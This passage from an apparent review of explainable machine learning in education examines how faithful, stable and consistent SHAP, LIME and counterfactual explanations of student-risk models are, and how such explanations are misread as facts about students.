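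Other datasets give less stable rankings. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) retrained models on 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. They also gave a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when equally good models rank correlated features in opposite orders. Suppose one training run produces a model that relies more on quizzes than on videos, and another produces a model that does the reverse. A faithful method must rank the two features differently for each model, so it can't also be stable, which would require the same ranking for both. A method can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the two features unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete.

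Correlated features don't necessarily swap ranks when a model is retrained. In Padi and colleagues' 2012 data, the two most strongly correlated features were position in the exercise sequence and session number, and their order hardly varied between runs because the model consistently relied more on position. Where ranks do swap, Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. Averaging suits a university that wants to know which records are generally useful. But a student who asks about a warning needs an explanation of the model that issued it, and that explanation should change if the university replaces the model with one that works differently.

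### Random weights and known rules

Another test checks whether an explanation depends on what the model has learned. The tester replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers and explains its predictions for the same students again. If the explanations barely change, they cannot have described the trained weights. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this check for image models in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018).

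In knowledge tracing, the test would catch a method that gave +1 to every correct answer and −1 to every wrong one. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call such explanations trivial in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, because they depend only on the student's data and rule out no possible model.

Passing the test is weak evidence that an explanation is correct, since a method's output could depend on the weights and still describe them wrongly. A correct explanation can also appear to fail. In a recurrent network with small random weights, the influence of old answers fades, as it often does in a trained network. An attribution that emphasises recent answers may therefore look similar for both networks, because it correctly reflects structure they share.

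A more direct test uses a model whose workings the tester already knows, as in Ana's table. Researchers often choose only the rule that generates the data, not the rule the model learns. They might generate records of students who fail when they both miss quizzes and submit late, train a network on those records, and check whether the explanation names those two features. If it names video time instead, the explainer may be wrong, or the network may have learned a chance pattern in the sample. The tester can tell which by running the network on many records that differ only in video time, or can avoid the ambiguity by writing the model by hand.

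Models with known workings are usually simple, and an explanation method that works on a small model may still fail on a large one.

### Asking people to predict the output

If an explanation describes a model well, a reader should be able to work out what the model will do. In forward simulation, which Jacovi and Goldberg credit to Doshi-Velez and Kim, people see an input and its explanation and predict the model's output. Their predictions can be marked right or wrong, unlike ratings of how convincing the explanation seems.

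An explanation can pass the simplest version of the test by only repeating the prediction, an example given by Günther and colleagues. Readers who are told that Ana's risk is 0.70 can state the output perfectly but learn nothing about the reason for it. Teachers can also guess many predictions from the student's record, so the experiment needs a comparison group that sees the record without an explanation.

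A harder test is to ask readers what the model would predict if one feature changed. Suppose a false explanation leads a teacher to believe that low video time caused Ana's warning. The teacher will expect the warning to disappear if Ana watches the videos, but the model would still flag her, so the teacher's wrong answer reveals the problem with the explanation. Readers may also answer wrongly because they misread an accurate chart, so the results depend on them as well as on the explanation.

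How well people perform a task using an explanation does not measure the explanation's faithfulness to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when a language model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model and make better decisions, even though the highlights never describe the model's reasoning.

### What education studies have measured

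Education researchers were slow to adopt these tests. Gunasekara and Saarela's 2024 umbrella review started from 49 reviews and examined ten that dealt with explainability in educational data mining and learning analytics. None discussed a metric for the quality of explanations, though some covered metrics for accuracy or fairness. Individual studies may still have measured explanation quality, since the umbrella review examined only other reviews.

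In *Explainable AI in Education*, the same researchers, Gunasekara and Saarela (2025), then trained a neural network and a decision tree on Open University data to predict who would pass. They used 14 features, including the number of assessments submitted, the average score and the number of clicks. The network was right for 92.09% of students and the tree for 89%. They reported the following scores for the explanations.

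| Model and explanation | Fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, feature importance | 100% | 100% |
| Neural network, LIME | 80% | 80% |
| Neural network, SHAP | 79.39% | 98.43% |

The abstract reports "great fidelity" for LIME and SHAP on the neural network. The study measured fidelity as the share of ten randomly chosen test students for whom the explanation and the network predicted the same class. An explanation can match the network's pass or fail prediction and still give the wrong features or weights.

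The tree was not trained to imitate the network, yet it matched the network's predictions at least as well as the explanations did. The network was wrong for about 8% of students and the tree for 11%. When there are only two classes, two models disagree about a student only if exactly one of them is wrong. On the same students, the network and the tree must therefore agree at least 81% of the time, compared with 80% for the explanations.

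The SHAP figure of 79.39% is also puzzling because the SHAP values and the reference prediction should add up to the network's output, apart from sampling error. A class computed from that sum should therefore match the network's class almost every time. Gunasekara and Saarela do not explain how they turned SHAP values into a separate prediction, and the figure may reflect that step more than SHAP itself.

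Gunasekara and Saarela measured the tree's fidelity differently. They retrained the tree on the same data with different random seeds and checked whether the copies made the same predictions. The tree's perfect score therefore shows that its training is repeatable. There was no separate explanation to test, because a tree's own rules match its predictions.

The study also describes stability in two ways, as the cosine similarity after adding noise to a student's record and as a comparison of two rounds of explanations. SHAP's higher score suggests that its results varied less than LIME's, but the two definitions of stability would measure different things. The abstract states that the network was more stable than the tree, especially with LIME, but the scores in the table contradict this.

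Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy and Explainable AI for Learning Analytics*, used a wider set of tests on data from a programming course. Their models used questionnaires and records, such as the number of coding errors, to predict which students would be in the bottom quarter. The table shows four of their six measures. Higher values are better in the first two columns, and lower values are better in the last two.

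| Model and method | Top features shared with the model's own ranking | Change in prediction, important features altered | Change in prediction, other features altered | Sensitivity to small input changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, SHAP | 0.70 | 0.0072 | 0.0036 | 3.23 |
| Logistic regression, LIME | 0.97 | 0.0081 | 0.0043 | 0.22 |
| Neural network, SHAP | not applicable | 0.0133 | 0.0023 | 0.21 |
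| Neural network, LIME | not applicable | 0.0135 | 0.0026 | 0.30 |

Li and colleagues conclude that LIME explained the logistic regression better and that SHAP explained the neural network better. The second conclusion is based on small differences. With either method, altering the features it ranked as important changed the network's predicted probability by about 1.3 percentage points, more than five times the effect of altering the other features.

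The first column supports LIME less than it seems to. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the student's value and the average. A student who missed the average number of quizzes therefore has a SHAP value of zero for missed quizzes, even if that feature has the largest weight in the model. SHAP can rank features differently from the weights and still be correct about the student.

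The network classified only 63.9% of students correctly. About three-quarters of students were not in the bottom group, so a model that never predicted the bottom group would be right more often if the test students had the same mix. A high faithfulness score for this network would mean that the explanation accurately described a poor predictor.

### What attributions cannot guarantee

Better tests can't remove every problem, because some questions can't be answered from an attribution. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP. Complete again means that the attributions add up. Linear means that if a model is a sum of separate effects, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's effect. They asked whether a reader can infer from such an attribution how the model behaves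 when one feature changes.

Two models can give a feature the same SHAP value even when increasing that feature would change their predictions in opposite directions. Suppose two models predict risk only from hours of video watched, and both give a risk of 0.40 to a student who watched five hours. Between four and six hours, each extra hour lowers the risk by 0.05 in the first model and raises it by 0.05 in the second. Everyone in the reference group watched less than four hours or more than six, and both models give that group an average risk of 0.30. Because video time is the only feature, its SHAP value in both models is 0.40 minus 0.30, or 0.10. But one more hour of video would change the student's risk to 0.35 in the first model and 0.45 in the second.

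Conversely, if the first model gave the reference group an average risk of 0.50, the attribution would become −0.10, even though the model's predictions for students who watch between four and six hours would not change.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general version of this under two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around the student's value, with part of the reference group outside that range. Ana's yes/no model does not meet this assumption. Second, the family of possible models must include models that combine the behaviour in question near the student with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this assumption. The theorem as stated does not cover support vector machines with a radial basis function kernel because their output has no straight pieces, though it can approximate them closely.

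Under these assumptions, any rule for reading the attribution satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Suppose the rule is meant to detect that more video raises the risk. Its sensitivity is then its lowest success rate on any model in the family where this is true, and its specificity is its lowest success rate on any model in the family where more video lowers the risk. A coin toss gets 0.5 for each, and no rule based only on the attribution can guarantee a better combination.

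Since a worst case may be rare, Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, the attribution had the opposite sign to the model's slope in 25% to 50% of cases. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, none of them about students, and changed individual features by up to 10% of their range to find the true effects. SHAP was about as accurate as guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but not reliably.

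Jacovi and Goldberg had already objected in 2020 to rejecting methods because of counterexamples. Every explanation simplifies the model, so it will fail on some input. They proposed measuring how faithful a method is for particular models and groups of inputs. This is a fair answer to a worst-case theorem, but it means a school has to test the method on its own model. The theorem also does not rule out explaining simple models, and Bilodeau and colleagues note that most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

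Their own solution is to test the model directly. A developer can add an hour of video to the student's data and run the model again to see whether the predicted risk falls. Broader questions require more runs. For ten features and a model with a limit on how fast its output can change, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a small effect more than 90% of the time, without false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so this exhaustive approach is infeasible for 420 features.

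Günther and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a different way. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced the prediction. They measure this complexity by how well the set can fit random labels. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative if the reader knows only that the model is a decision tree, but informative if the reader also knows that the tree is shallow. A counterfactual is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but informative if the reader knows a limit on how fast the model's output changes.

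Suppose a suggested change gives a student a risk of 0.30, and the developer guarantees that an hour of video never changes the risk by more than 0.02. The student would then stay below the cut-off of 0.50 with up to nine hours more or less video than suggested. Without the guarantee, the suggestion is certain to work only for the exact record the program tested. Günther and colleagues note that developers can build models that always come with harmless-looking explanations. So such guarantees need checking, as do the limits stated on an explanation card.

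## When explanation methods disagree about the same students

A developer who doubts one explanation can run a second method on the same student, but the two explanations often conflict. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, since a LIME weight and a Shapley value are different quantities. They judged disagreement by comparing the top features, their order, and whether each feature raised or lowered the prediction.

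### Measuring disagreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common:

$$\text{FA} = \frac{|\,\text{top}_k(A) \cap \text{top}_k(B)\,|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, and sign agreement counts it only if it has the same sign. Spearman's rank correlation uses the whole ranking:

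$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *d*ᵢ is the difference between a feature's two ranks and *n* is the number of features. The result is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

These measures can give opposite results. Suppose method A ranks six features of a student's record, and a developer wants to know whether method B or method C agrees more closely with that ranking.

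| Feature | Rank in A | Rank in B | Rank in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed quizzes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Late submissions | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Few sessions | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Low video time | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| No forum posts | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Weekend study | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| **Top-three feature agreement with A** | | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| **Rank correlation with A** | | 0.54 | 0.94 |

Of B and C, only B is a perfect match by feature agreement, but C is much closer by rank correlation. A teacher who will act on three features, in any order, should prefer feature agreement.

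Neither measure takes account of how large the scores are. The Jensen-Shannon distance does, after scaling each explanation's scores to add up to 1:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac12\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i+q_i}{2}$$

The Jensen-Shannon distance between two explanations runs from 0 when their scores are identical to 1 when they have no feature in common. If one method gives three features scores of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 and another gives them 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the rank correlation is 1 but the distance is 0.46.

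Feature agreement also needs to be compared with the agreement expected by chance. Two random lists of *k* features out of *n* share *k*/*n* of their features on average. Krishna and colleagues, for example, compared the top five features for a model that used seven to predict a risk score for criminal defendants. Two random lists of five would have shared 71% of their features on average.

Their other measures show the disagreement more clearly. For a neural network trained on the same defendants, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on more than one case. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs ranked fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. Some methods did agree. For example, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on photographs divided into large regions.

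### Five methods on five online courses

Swamy and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for recurrent networks that predict who will pass an online course. Their logs came from courses that EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, ran between 2013 and 2015. They removed the students who were almost certain to fail, which left 19,805 of 75,992.

| Course | Weeks | Students | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
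| Digital Signal Processing 1 | 10 | 5,629 | 26.8% |
| Digital Signal Processing 2 | 10 | 4,012 | 23.1% |
| Geomatics | 15 | 452 | 45.1% |
| African Cities | 13 | 5,643 | 9.9% |
| Microcontrollers | 13 | 4,069 | 5.1% |

They trained one network per course on the 42 weekly features. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for passing and failing students, was above 90% in every course. From each course, they picked 50 students who passed and 50 who failed, spread evenly over the range of predicted probabilities to include confident errors and borderline cases. They explained every prediction with LIME, KernelSHAP, PermutationSHAP, DiCE and the contrastive explanation method, and scaled all the scores to between 0 and 1.

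For the first signal processing course, the five methods' top-five lists contained 13 distinct features, on a scale from 5 if the lists were identical to 25 if they had nothing in common. The methods differed more about timing. LIME placed all the importance in the second half of the course, so a teacher with its list would have seen no reason to intervene early. The contrastive method also gave importance to the first week, including the share of videos a student had watched, and was the only method to emphasise clicks on quizzes.

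To compare all the courses at once, Swamy and colleagues used principal component analysis, which compresses lists of numbers into a few that preserve most of the variation. They plotted one point for each combination of method and course, and the points clustered by method, not by course. The two SHAP variants almost coincided and DiCE was close to them, while LIME was far from the other methods. The Jensen-Shannon distances showed the same pattern. Rank correlations depended more on the course. In the microcontrollers course, every pair of methods correlated strongly except the pairs that included LIME. Swamy and colleagues concluded that the choice of explainer affects the importance scores much more than the model and the data do.

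### A test against the course's prerequisites

Disagreement doesn't show which method is right, so Swamy and colleagues tested three of the methods against an outside standard. The instructor of the first signal processing course supplied a map of the skills taught each week and what each depends on. Week 5 builds on weeks 3 and 4, and week 9 builds on weeks 5 and 6. The researchers trained new networks to predict whether a student would score above average on the assignment in week 5 or week 9, using behaviour up to and including that week. Then they checked whether the three methods highlighted behaviour in the prerequisite weeks.

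| Method | Week 5 assignment (needs weeks 3 and 4) | Week 9 assignment (needs weeks 5 and 6) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Time on problems and speed between quiz attempts, in weeks 4 and 5 | Speed between attempts in weeks 7 to 9 and video replays in week 9; prerequisites missed |
| PermutationSHAP | The same two features in week 4, with importance spread over many others | The same two features, mainly in weeks 8 and 9, and to a lesser extent week 6 |
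| Contrastive method | Mostly week 5, plus speed between attempts and watching ahead in week 4 | Mostly week 9, plus a moderate score for video time in weeks 5 and 6 |

Swamy and colleagues count the week 5 result as a partial success for all three methods. Week 4 is a prerequisite for week 5, but it is also the week immediately before, so a method that favoured recent behaviour would pass without detecting any prerequisite. Week 9 is a better test because its prerequisites come three and four weeks earlier, and for that week the methods mostly pointed to recent weeks instead.

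Failing this test doesn't make an explanation unfaithful either. The map describes what students need to know, but the network may have predicted their marks without using it. Its inputs recorded only behaviour, such as time and clicks, not whether the answers were right. If the network relied on last week's activity, a faithful explanation would identify that activity and not the prerequisites. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that they could not examine which features the model actually used.

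### How the design affected the gap

Some of the measured disagreement comes from how the study made the methods comparable. The clearest example is LIME, which selects at most ten inputs by default. If it selected SHAP's ten highest-ranked inputs out of 420, in the same order, and gave the other 410 a weight of zero, those 410 would tie. With tied inputs sharing an average rank, the correlation between the two rankings would be only 0.26. The default limit therefore makes a low rank correlation between LIME and SHAP almost unavoidable, even when they agree on which inputs matter most.

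In the follow-up study, *Trusting the Explainers*, Swamy, Du and colleagues (2023) compared LIME and SHAP on nine courses. Because of LIME's limit, they compared each method's top ten features instead of exact scores. They used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. LIME and SHAP still chose very different features for the same courses, so the limit doesn't explain the whole gap. The Jaccard similarities and the rank correlations also formed quite different patterns across the courses, so they called the choice of measure essential.

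Counterfactual methods don't produce importance scores, so the 2022 study had to derive them. The contrastive method's score grows with the size of a feature's change, while DiCE's built-in score reflects how often a feature changes across the counterfactuals it suggests. A feature that changed slightly in every counterfactual would get the top score under DiCE's rule and a low one under the contrastive method's. Swamy and colleagues were surprised that the two methods looked so different, and the way the scores were derived may be part of the reason.

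Dropping the signs, by contrast, hid some disagreement. The 2022 study used absolute values, so two methods would count as agreeing even if one scored a habit as helping a student and the other scored it as hurting. The 2023 study found conflicts of this kind. SHAP gave a negative score to the number of different problems a student attempted in two mathematics and engineering courses, while LIME's score was neutral or positive. For attempting quizzes early, LIME's score was positive and SHAP's was negative, so a teacher would draw opposite advice from the two methods.

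The clustering by method is also limited evidence for Swamy and colleagues' suggestion that an explainer might favour certain features regardless of the model. All five networks had the same architecture and features, and two of the five datasets came from successive runs of the same course with different students. If the networks learned similar things, faithful explanations of them would also be similar, so each method's points would cluster even if the method described every network correctly. Explaining networks with random weights would test the suggestion directly.

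### Different questions, one ranked list

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that disagreement is informative only if the methods treat absent features the same way, start from the same baseline, follow the same path from it and sample the same kind of altered inputs. Otherwise they compute different quantities, so their results need not match. In the 2022 study, KernelSHAP and PermutationSHAP came closest to meeting these conditions, and they agreed.

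Even similar explanation methods can disagree. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that eight popular methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and several based on gradients, all approximate the model near the case being explained. They differ in which nearby cases they consider and how they penalise errors. The paper also proves a "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method can give the best approximation in every neighbourhood.

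Attributions and counterfactuals differ even more. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) describes the difference in terms of necessity and sufficiency. A feature value is necessary to the extent that changing it alone can alter the prediction, and sufficient to the extent that the prediction stays the same when that value is fixed and other features change. With a cut-off of 0.25, Ana's late submissions have a necessity of zero, because submitting on time would not by itself clear her flag, yet their Shapley value is still 0.25. Both numbers are correct, but they would count as a disagreement in a comparison of the two methods.

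This defence works for a developer who knows which question each method answers. A teacher usually sees one ranked list under a heading such as "reasons for this warning", and isn't told that another method would have ranked the reasons differently. In the signal processing course, a teacher whose software uses LIME looks at the later weeks, while one whose software uses the contrastive method also looks at the first week. The disagreement is then harmful even if both lists are correct, because the teacher doesn't know which question the list answers.

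Experts who see both explanations don't have a reliable way to choose between them. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and data scientists pairs of explanations chosen because they disagreed strongly. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option and Gradient × Input in 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours explanations that seem plausible, whether or not they are faithful to the model. Of the 14 participants who met such conflicts in their own work, 12 either resolved them with personal rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve them.

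Faithfulness tests can conflict as well, so they don't always settle which explanation to use. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that three existing measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. A developer therefore has to decide first what the explanation is for. If a tutor wants to know which single change would clear a warning, a counterfactual provides that information, and its low correlation with SHAP doesn't matter.

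### Accuracy and disagreement

Explanations might disagree because the model is poor. Silva, Silva and Nonato (2024), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Feature Attribution Methods and Model Performance*, tested this on two small sets of student records. One covered 269 students from an e-learning system who had low or high grades; the researchers left out the middle group. The other covered 132 students in an introductory programming course in Brazil. They trained a neural network on each set, saved copies of it during training, and explained every copy's predictions with nine methods.

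Silva and colleagues measured each copy's area under the ROC curve and the average agreement between methods, using four of the measures from Krishna and colleagues and every possible list length. The methods agreed more on copies that predicted better. The correlation between area under the curve and agreement was above 0.8 for 87.5% of the combinations of measure and list length in the programming data, and for 79% in the other data. Most of the exceptions involved feature agreement on long lists, where the overlap approaches 100% for any model. Silva and colleagues recommend getting a model's area under the curve to at least 0.8 before explaining it.

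The advice is sensible, but every point in the experiment is the same network at a different stage of training, and a network near the start of training has almost random weights. Accuracy and agreement can both rise just because training continues. Agreement may rise because training makes a few features much more influential than the rest, so that any method can rank them. The result doesn't show that the more accurate of two fully trained models will produce less disagreement. The test sets were also tiny, with about 40 and 20 students.

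Other results suggest that high accuracy does not ensure that explanation methods agree. Swamy and colleagues' networks had balanced accuracies above 90%, but their explanations still differed widely. Krishna and colleagues found that disagreement on their tabular data was at least as strong for a neural network as for logistic regression, and suggested that it may grow with a model's complexity. A school that replaces a simple model with a more accurate but more complex one could therefore get more disagreement between explanations.

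### One course, score by score

In the most recent study, Lu and colleagues tracked disagreement through a semester. They explained the recurrent network that predicts grades in a data structures course, using records of 244 students with 42 assessments each. They trained and tuned the network on three semesters and tested it on the 67 students of a fourth. After 24 assessments, it identified 19 of the 24 students who finished below a C and wrongly flagged one of the other 43. They then applied Gradient SHAP and DiCE after every assessment from the fifth to the last. For DiCE, they scored each assessment by how often the method's suggestions changed it.

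The two methods' rankings disagreed more as scores came in. By the end, almost no assessment had the same rank in both lists. The average Kendall rank correlation levelled off near 0.2. This correlation is the share of pairs that both lists put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so if there were no ties, 0.2 means that the lists agreed on about 60% of pairs and disagreed on 40%. Lu and colleagues left out feature agreement because they compared complete lists, which always overlap fully.

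Part of the decline in rank agreement comes from the measure itself, because the agreement expected by chance falls as the number of assessments grows. Two random orderings of *n* items have one item in the same position on average, which gives a rank agreement of 0.20 for 5 assessments and 0.02 for 42. Kendall's correlation also fell during the semester, even though its chance level is always zero, so the methods did increasingly disagree.

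Lu and colleagues also compared each method's ranking partway through the semester with its final ranking. A tutor can use this comparison to judge whether today's advice will still apply after the next few assignments.

| Agreement with the method's own final ranking | Gradient SHAP | DiCE | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20, after 20 assessments | just over 0.5 | about 0.5 | 0.48 |
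| Kendall's rank correlation, from the 15th assessment | about 0.4 | about 0.6 | 0 |

The paper interprets the first row as showing that half of the first 20 assessments stay in a student's final top 20, but random lists would overlap almost as much. Feature agreement must later rise towards 1, because after the last assessment each ranking is compared with itself. The second row is better evidence of stability, and it favours DiCE.

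DiCE's advantage may come partly from ties. DiCE scores each assessment by the share of suggestions that change it, so when there are only a few suggestions, few scores are possible and many assessments will score zero. If the software lists tied assessments in course order, that order will look stable all semester, but the stability won't show what the network relies on.

### Trusting only what both methods find

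To handle the disagreement, Lu and colleagues propose that, for each flagged student, the instructor look for assessments that both methods rank as influential and direct help there. If there are none, the instructor picks one of the two explanations and can check it against the assessments that both methods rank highly for the course as a whole, which are Homework 1 to 4 and Homework 6.

For individual students, two methods can easily satisfy the rule by chance. If each method names five assessments, two random lists share at least one 73% of the time after 24 assessments and 49% of the time after 42. A single shared assessment is therefore weak support for spending an hour of a tutor's time on it. A stricter rule could require more overlap than chance would produce, but it would leave more students without a shared target.

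The course-wide list is much less likely to be an accident, since both methods independently put early homework near the top. Lu and colleagues argue that the pattern doesn't just reflect the grading scheme, because early homework ranks higher even though all 14 assignments count equally towards the grade. But the network may well have learned to depend on early homework because of how it was trained. In every pass through the data, it made one prediction after each of the 42 assessments, so the first score took part in all 42 updates and the final exam in only one. Both methods' explanations would then be right about this network, but another training schedule might have produced a network that relied on other assessments.

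Agreement is also weak evidence when the methods share a flaw. Gradient SHAP averages the network's gradients, and the original version of DiCE searches by following them. Both may also run the network on combinations of scores that no student would have. If the network gives strange predictions for such inputs, both explanations can be wrong in the same way. In a course where missed quizzes and low video time always coincide, two methods that both infer absent features from the known ones will attribute part of Ana's risk to her video time, although her model ignores it. Lu and colleagues call agreement a heuristic that raises confidence, and they warn that statistical dependence between features can produce it.

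A developer can deliberately train a network so that explanation methods agree about it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds their disagreement to the loss that the network is trained to minimize, which lets the developer adjust how much the explanation methods disagree. This may make the network easier to explain, but it also removes the reason to treat agreement as independent confirmation.

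The rule can also discard correct information. With the cut-off at 0.25, DiCE's only single-change suggestion for Ana would be to do the quizzes, while SHAP would list both the quizzes and the late submissions. The intersection leaves out the late submissions, which account for 0.25 of her risk. Lu and colleagues could test their rule by replacing the assessments that both methods name with neutral scores and measuring how much the prediction changes, then doing the same for an equal number that only one method names. If replacing the shared assessments doesn't change the prediction more, agreement between the methods hasn't helped identify the assessments that affect it most.

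## From patterns in the model to claims about students

A university that acts on explanations assumes that explanations of individual students' predictions describe the whole class, that patterns in the model are facts about students, that associations are causes, and that last year's patterns still hold this year. Each of these assumptions can be wrong even if every explanation describes the model perfectly.

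### From one student to the class

The simplest summary of a class is the average of each feature's attributions. Suppose a programming course has 50 beginners and 50 students who have programmed before, and all of them skip the lecture videos. The model gives a risk of 0.40 to any student who watches the videos. Skipping them raises the risk to 0.60 for a beginner and lowers it to 0.20 for an experienced student. If the reference for each student is someone with the same background who watches the videos, skipping has an attribution of +0.20 for each beginner and −0.20 for each experienced student, so the class average is zero. A course leader who reads only the average will conclude that the model ignores video habits, although skipping the videos changes every prediction by 0.20.

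Developers usually average the sizes without the signs, which gives 0.20 here. This average shows that the feature matters, but not that the model treats the two groups in opposite ways.

The average size of a feature's contributions also understates how much a rare feature matters for the students who have it. Suppose a model adds up the effects of its features. A registered disability adds 0.40 to the predicted risk and applies to 5% of students, while late enrolment adds 0.10 and applies to half. Measured against the class average, the disability contributes 0.38 for students who have one and −0.02 for everyone else, so its average size is 0.038. Late enrolment contributes 0.05 or −0.05, so its average size is 0.05 and it ranks higher for the class. Yet for a student with a disability, the disability counts more than seven times as much as the enrolment date.

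Global and local results can therefore differ without either being wrong. Lu and colleagues cite *Practical early prediction of students' performance using machine learning and eXplainable AI* by Jang and colleagues (2022) as an early case of substantial differences between global and local SHAP results. However, *Analyzing dropout of students and an explainable prediction of academic performance* by Paul, Sarker and colleagues (2025) lists that study's method as LIME. Jang and colleagues chose their features after a focus group with 12 educators, parents and policymakers, then compared nine algorithms. Logistic regression performed best overall, ahead of a neural network and a support vector machine. Even logistic regression can produce such differences, because its SHAP values depend on how far each student is from the average.

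A SHAP dependence plot shows detail that an average hides. It has one point per student, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its attribution on the vertical axis. In the programming course, the students who skip the videos would form two clumps, at +0.20 and −0.20, and colouring the points by background would show why. A partial dependence plot looks similar but can hide this split. To draw one, a program sets the feature to the same value for all students, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for each value. In this class the average prediction is 0.40 whether everyone watches the videos or everyone skips them, so the plot is a flat line. Drawing a separate line for each student makes the split visible.

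With hundreds of features, there are too many plots to inspect individually. A developer can instead cluster the students by their attributions, which would separate the beginners from the experienced students without anyone specifying the groups. The developer still chooses the number of clusters and names them.

A study of an introductory Java course illustrates how names can do harm. Lu and colleagues cite the study (Hoq et al., 2023) as a case where SHAP produced unexpected patterns that needed further analysis. Hoq and colleagues predicted final exam grades from seven measures of how students worked on 50 programming assignments. Their model combined a support vector machine with two other algorithms. For some students, high assignment scores lowered the predicted exam grade. To find out why, the researchers grouped the students by their scores and by how many wrong solutions they had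 submitted. Students with high scores and few wrong submissions averaged 0.58 in the exam, below the overall average of 0.64.

Hoq and colleagues suspected that this group mixed experts with students who had copied from them. They divided it by exam grade into "expert" and "cheating" parts, whose average grades were 0.80 and 0.48, and took the significant difference as a sign that the two parts differed in competence. But groups divided by exam grade will always differ in exam grade, so the test cannot distinguish cheating from exam nerves or from an exam that covered different skills. The averages also imply that about two-thirds of the group fell into the "cheating" part. The model may have lowered its predictions for these students, as the SHAP explanations indicate, but the accusation needs evidence from their code, and Hoq and colleagues left plagiarism detection to future work. A follow-up,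 *Explaining Explainability*, examines more closely the programming patterns in each profile where the SHAP explanations are hard to understand.

### From the model to the records

A model trained on student records can pick up patterns that have little to do with learning. In Gheisari and Salarian's data, for example, enrolment status directly revealed the outcome. In subtler cases, a feature is a legitimate input but can't support the conclusions people draw from it.

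Some input features are part of the outcome being predicted. In the data structures course that Lu and colleagues studied, homework makes up 40% of the final grade, the two exams another 40%, and lab exercises and online activities 10% each. By the end of the semester, the network's inputs include every component of the grade it predicts, so a high attribution partly reflects how much a component counts toward that grade. Homework may still be a good early sign of trouble, but its attribution is not independent evidence that homework teaches students what they need.

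Other features become available too late to be useful for a warning. Suppose a student decides in week 6 to give up on a course and stops logging in. A model trained on activity totals for the whole course will predict a fail, and SHAP will correctly attribute the prediction to the low number of sessions. But the student had few sessions because they had decided to give up, and the total isn't available until the course is over. For a warning in week 4, developers have to compute every feature from the first four weeks only, for past students as well as current ones.

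A model can also learn a shortcut that relies on someone else's judgement. If tutors record a meeting whenever a student seems to be struggling, the number of meetings will predict failure well. A faithful explanation will list the meetings as the main reason for a warning. The tutors then learn little from the warning, because they had already identified these students.

A related problem is that when developers leave out a demographic feature, the model can often infer it from other features, called proxies. Suppose two schools are equally large, and minority students make up 90% of school A and 10% of school B. A model that receives only the name of the school gives everyone in A a risk of 0.30 and everyone in B a risk of 0.10. With a cut-off of 0.20, it flags 90% of the minority students and 10% of the others. SHAP with independent replacement values gives minority status an attribution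 of zero, because the model never receives it. Even if the model did receive it, the attribution could still be close to zero, since the school already predicts the outcome just as well.

This matters for common findings about which attributes drive a model's predictions. *An Explainable Stacking Ensemble Framework for Student Academic Performance Prediction* reports that absence days and visited resources dominate its model's predictions, while demographic attributes "contribute negligibly" according to SHAP. A university could easily take such a result as evidence that the model is fair. Conversely, *Explainable Learning Analytics* (Tiukhova, Vemuri et al., 2024) describes a study in which the strong effect of sensitive demographic factors on a model's predictions raised concerns about its fairness.

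Low SHAP values for demographic features don't establish fairness. Besides the problem of proxies, a characteristic that few students share will usually have a small average SHAP value, as the disability did, even if it strongly affects the predictions for the students who have it. SHAP also doesn't use students' real results, so it can't show whether a model makes more mistakes about one group than another.

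High values for a demographic feature don't prove unfairness either. Suppose the same attendance record goes with a high risk in one group and a low risk in another, perhaps because one group commutes further. Removing the demographic feature could then make the predictions less accurate for both groups.

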